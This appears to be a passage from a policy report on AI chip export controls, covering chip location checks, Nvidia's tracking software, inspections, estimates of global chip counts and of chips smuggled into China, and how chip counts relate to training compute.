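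It is easier to leave a smuggled chip disconnected. Location checks then cannot show that it is in China, and the only sign of trouble is that it has stopped responding from Malaysia. Investigators need a list of which chips should be responding, and they have to distinguish missing chips from broken or unused ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would disappear each year for innocent reasons.

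Daily checks would still have been useful against the smuggling that The Information described, because thousands of chips would have stopped responding at once when the smugglers took the servers apart. Such checks cannot detect chips that smugglers divert in transit, before anyone has connected them.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026).

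Six months later, the software had become much less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

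EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and data from the servers to locate chips. Customers can show the results to BIS auditors. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to a company that refuses. Nvidia reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

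### Nvidia's objections and Foster's account

In August 2025 Nvidia urged the US government not to require tracking or remote shutdown features in the company's chips, calling such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Attackers who found a flaw in a feature built into every chip could exploit it in all of them. Customers may also refuse to buy a chip if they think a foreign government can monitor it or turn it off.

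The fear of a shutdown feature had some basis. Foster told Reuters that his original 2025 plan included preventing unlicensed chips from starting. The bill is narrower. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, quotes a clause saying that the Act does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). This answers the worry about shutdown, but any software that communicates with outside systems can still have flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to location verification itself.

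In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also questioned whether the checks would work, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

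Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product make it believable. By the end of November, Nvidia was promoting location checks as part of its export compliance, so it is hard to argue that they are infeasible. Nvidia can still object to a legal mandate without contradicting itself, because it can change or withdraw its own software if somebody finds a flaw.

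On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. A year earlier, the company had called one alleged scheme far-fetched.

### China's reaction

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over the security of the H20, the chip it had designed for China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such hidden controls.

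The regulators had reason to ask about the bill, because it also covers chips that American companies lawfully sell to China. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and suspicion of Nvidia furthers that aim whether or not the H20 had a hidden tracker. When Congress moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

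### Sending inspectors

An inspection can reveal things that measuring a chip's response time cannot, such as unopened boxes or another company's staff running the servers. But BIS has few inspectors. In 2023 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It made well over a thousand checks a year across all controlled products. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects four times a year, once they were all running, would take 468 visits. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap.

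Inspectors can also be deceived. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the dummy servers carried serial-number stickers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identities of everyone present and confirming that the machines run. They also discuss video inspections, which are cheaper but easier to fake.

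Another suggestion is to ask owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and has secretly sent 100 to China. If BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 10 of the 1,000 are missing, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Random requests are therefore much better at detecting large diversions than small ones. They also need a reliable register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS does not have. Rehman notes that the March version of the Act would allow but not require Commerce to keep records of each exported chip's location and user.

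### Malaysia's export permits

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips from the country or ship them through it. Exporters must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance.

Smugglers are unlikely to apply for a permit, but Malaysian law lets officials punish anyone who ships without one, and they don't have to prove a violation of US rules. Malaysia can't learn from the permits who holds the chips that stay in the country. The ministry could check permits much more effectively if the US government gave it the list of importers that the ministry has requested.

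### Chips in the right place with an undisclosed user

None of these location checks can show who is using a chip over a network. The Blackwells that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have passed every check, because Indosat kept them there. The chip's key identifies the hardware, so it stays the same whether the job comes from an Indonesian bank or a developer in Shanghai. It also stays the same if the data centre's owner sells the whole company to a Chinese buyer.

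Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. They propose auditing cloud companies by comparing the computing capacity each customer receives with the company's records. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, separately addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

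## Counting the chips

BIS could use location checks to find where a known chip is, but no public list of the world's AI chips exists. Researchers therefore have to estimate who has how much computing power from chip makers' sales, data centre sites, companies' own statements and customs records. Each source records chips at a different stage between the factory and the user, so two careful estimates can differ without either being wrong.

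### Chip makers' sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates chip sales from revenue in its database *AI Chip Sales*. For Nvidia, it starts with revenue from data-centre computing products, excluding networking equipment. It subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price.

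In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, for example, this computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97 percent of that was hardware, and H100s and H200s made up 80 percent of the hardware, Nvidia earned about $79 billion from those two chips. At Epoch's average price for 2024, about $28,200, that comes to 2.8 million chips. Across Epoch's price range of $25,000 to $32,000, the estimate falls from 3.2 million chips to 2.5 million.

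The price is uncertain because large buyers get discounts and because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others in complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38 percent more than its chips alone.

In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. Huang was counting each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip as a GPU, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few.

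Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it gets through Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's remarks about its AI revenue, then divides that by a price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch relies on analysts' figures. In most of the database's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

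Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened in January 2026. In July the New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, gave Epoch's count as about 20 million chips. The two figures use different units, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

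Sales figures include chips not yet installed in a data centre, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, but the capacity to run AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Data centre sites

Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre holds by dividing its power capacity by the power each chip needs. Planning documents often give the capacity, and satellite images show the cooling equipment, the electrical substation and whether the building is finished. An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, network equipment and cooling also need electricity. Each H100 therefore accounts for about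 1.4 kilowatts of a site's capacity.

Suppose a company opens a 100-megawatt data centre and reports spending $2 billion on servers. The table shows two estimates of the number of chips, one based on the power and one based on the cost.

| Evidence | Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| 100 megawatts | The same, but the site is half full | 36,000 | 36,000 |
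| 100 megawatts | B200s at 2 kilowatts each | 50,000 | 115,000 |
| $2 billion | H100s at $35,000 each | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| $2 billion | H100s at $24,000 each | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| $2 billion | B200s at $45,000 each | 44,000 | 102,000 |

The prices include each chip's share of the server's cost. Epoch AI found that public listings for H100 servers come to about $35,000 per chip, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest cloud companies paid about $24,000 in 2025. The B200 price is near the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range for Nvidia's large Blackwell racks.

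If the chips are H100s bought at the listed price, the chip count estimated from cost is a fifth lower than the count estimated from electrical power. A bulk discount is enough to make the cost estimate the higher one. The chip generation matters more, since assuming B200s instead of H100s raises the computing power estimated from electricity by about 60 percent and that estimated from cost by nearly 80 percent. An analyst therefore learns more from finding out when the servers arrived, and so which chips were on sale, than from measuring the site's electrical power to the nearest megawatt.

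The reported cost and power can also cover different things. If the $2 billion included a building that cost $10 million per megawatt, only $1 billion would be left for servers, enough for 29,000 H100s at the listed price. If the 100 megawatts were for the servers alone and cooling used additional power, the site could run about 80,000. A company may also announce the full planned capacity of a site that has only one working hall.

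Chip counts at individual data centres are useful as a minimum for a company's total. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data centres that serve Anthropic to check Amazon's total. Sites can also be compared with each other. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus II.

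*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a dataset of individual clusters around the world, which Epoch now maintains. In March 2025 it covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The researchers believed that the dataset still showed each country's share broadly correctly. That depends on coverage being similar across countries, and Chinese companies have had good reason to say little about their chips since 2022. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as a lower bound.

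Uneven coverage can change the result greatly. Suppose the dataset shows five times as much computing power in the United States as in China. If it includes a fifth of the American total and a tenth of the Chinese total, the real ratio is 2.5 to 1.

### Companies' own statements

A company's own figures can be the most exact because it knows what it has, but it chooses what to count. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed only the chips it used for the work it was describing. A cloud company that wants customers may give the number of chips it has ordered, and a chip maker may count pieces of silicon, as Huang did.

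Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses such statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide the chips sold among the companies that own them. Chips that Epoch cannot assign to an owner go into an "Other" category. Most of these are Nvidia chips, for which Epoch has no full breakdown. Epoch calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

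OpenAI and Anthropic would rank low on a list of chip owners because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI therefore launched a separate dataset in September 2026 that estimates how much computing power five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). An earlier Epoch analysis found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total. Epoch expected that share to rise because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

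### Customs records

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, so Taiwan's export records are a good place to start tracking the chips. Epoch's import database combines customs records from many countries with estimates of what China makes for itself.

Customs officers classify goods by numbered codes, and no code covers only AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and separate accelerators under 8473.30, which also include ordinary computers and parts. Researchers therefore look for high prices. A shipment of 100 machines worth $40 million almost certainly contains AI servers, but if a shipment mixes AI servers with other goods under the same code, it may be impossible to tell them apart.

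Countries also record the same journey differently. Taiwan lists a server under the country it is shipped to, while China lists it under the country where it was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, according to Nanos and colleagues.

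Nvidia's accounts cannot fill this gap, because the company now reports revenue by customers' billing location. Notebookcheck calculated that Malaysia's imports from February to April 2025, mostly from Nvidia, were worth about $5.33 billion. That was roughly 13 percent of Nvidia's sales for the quarter, enough that US rules would normally require the company to report Malaysia separately. But Nvidia records each sale under the country where the buyer is billed, such as Singapore or the United States, wherever the servers go.

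### The American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (商傳媒). Epoch AI also reported older data on known clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent.

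China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of the computing power, because its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Export controls and weak domestic production both contribute to this gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

As a rough check, figures from Epoch's work on smuggling imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8 to 9 percent of the roughly 22 million worldwide. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than China's total at the end of 2025.

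These shares are based on where the chips are, so they leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress's estimate of this rented capacity, about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, would increase China's 2025 total by roughly half. Some of the 72 percent in the United States may also serve Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre there and use it from China.

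### Chips smuggled to China

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were moving relatively few AI chips into China but expected the trade to grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its central estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000.

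The range is wide because CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year, and both numbers are uncertain. Journalists' reports suggested between 38 and 150 sellers, and between about 200 and 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the published range is narrower.

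Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate so far. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That is three times what China got from all its lawful H20 purchases before the April 2025 ban. The table compares this estimate with the CNAS figures and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS work to 2025. The 90 percent ranges are in brackets.

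| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch estimates 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power, mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites a similar number, over 450,000 chips in two years. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

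Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, based on resale, it adapted the CNAS method of counting sellers and added an allowance for chips that never pass through the grey market. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it listed the diversions alleged by prosecutors and journalists, discounted them for claims that might be false or overstated, and scaled up for undiscovered cases. This gave about 530,000.

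Epoch's estimate depends most on the share of diversion that it assumes investigators have found. Epoch puts this share at about a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 chips are known to have reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000, 25 percent implies 400,000 and 10 percent implies a million. Nobody can measure this rate directly, and chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion.

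Most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations also come from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). The Megaspeed figure represents the roughly 50,000 chips that separate the 136,000 in the customs data from the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at the company's sites. Some or all of those 50,000 may never have gone to China, a possibility that Epoch's model allows for.

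Epoch treated the two cases as separate in April 2026, but the December indictment connected them, so the list may count some servers twice.

Averaging the two estimates made the final range narrower than either one's range. That is reasonable if their errors are independent, but some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The low end looks more secure than the high end because documented allegations already come close to it.

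Newer work relies more on trade records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 70,000 to 90,000 chips at $35,000 to $45,000 each. Some of the difference may come from ordinary servers or recording errors.

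In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that appear explicitly in six months of trade data and government records. This method avoids guessing at undetected cases, but C4ADS says the count almost certainly understates the real volume.

Nanos and colleagues give the highest recent figures, with at least about $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia had average declared values of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. If the whole $11 billion were spent on Blackwells at $45,000 each, it would buy about 240,000 chips, or 560,000 H100-equivalents, in less than a year. Epoch's median estimate for all of 2025 was 480,000.

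Nanos and colleagues believe even more chips reach China from the United States. Some of that trade may be legal, because licensed H200s also take this route and customs codes do not distinguish them from smuggled Blackwells.

SemiAnalysis separately estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. At 2 kilowatts each, it would run 750,000 B200s, equivalent in computing power to 1.7 million H100s. Both results are well above Epoch's median, but they include most of another year of smuggling. SemiAnalysis shares the details only with subscribers, as it does for its DeepSeek estimate.

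### Whose chips are they?

Even a perfect count of chips would not settle whom to assign them to. Suppose a leasing company in Singapore owns 10,000 B200s at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The leasing company belongs to an American cloud group, which rents all the chips to a developer in Shanghai.

| Chips assigned to | Who has the 10,000 chips | Country | Where such a count appears |
|---|---|---|---|
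| Legal owner | The leasing company | Singapore | Loan documents and company accounts |
| Corporate group | The cloud group | United States | Datasets of chip owners |
| Tenant | The developer | China | Datasets of chip users |
| Host country | The data centre in Johor | Malaysia | Customs records and lists of clusters |

All four rows are correct. A lender cares about the legal owner because the owner's chips secure the loan. Someone comparing American and Chinese models needs to know the tenant. The location matters because Malaysian inspectors can enter the building, and the parent company matters because the American parent can order its subsidiary to close the account.

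Public datasets do not always apply one of these definitions strictly. Epoch AI says it attributes ownership without fixed legal or financial criteria because it wants to describe who controls the chips. This approach makes sense for a cloud company that has moved its chips into a financing subsidiary, but it is harder to apply to Megaspeed, whose ownership on paper may not show who controlled it.

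The same problem affects the whole AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place there. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activities within its borders. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

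An analyst who mixes the methods can count the same chips twice. If the analyst adds China's rented chips to its national total but also leaves them in Malaysia's, the 10,000 B200s are counted as 20,000. If the analyst leaves rentals out of both totals, the chips aren't counted at all.

### From chips to training runs

Outsiders cannot work out how many operations a developer used to train a model just from the number of chips it has. At the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's training, the 71,000 H100s in the 100-megawatt example would perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. But the developer may use most of them to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, and only the developer knows how many it uses for each purpose.

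Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

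Anthropic had corrected an outside figure before. According to Willison (2025), after an article about Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company told the article's writer that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Kaplan's statement is consistent with estimates of Anthropic's chips, since a company can rent many chips and use only some of them to train any one model. But it casts doubt on the common practice of guessing the size of a training run from a developer's spending or its model's capabilities. A government that sets a threshold in operations, as President Biden's 2023 order did, would need the developer or its cloud provider to report how many operations a training run used.
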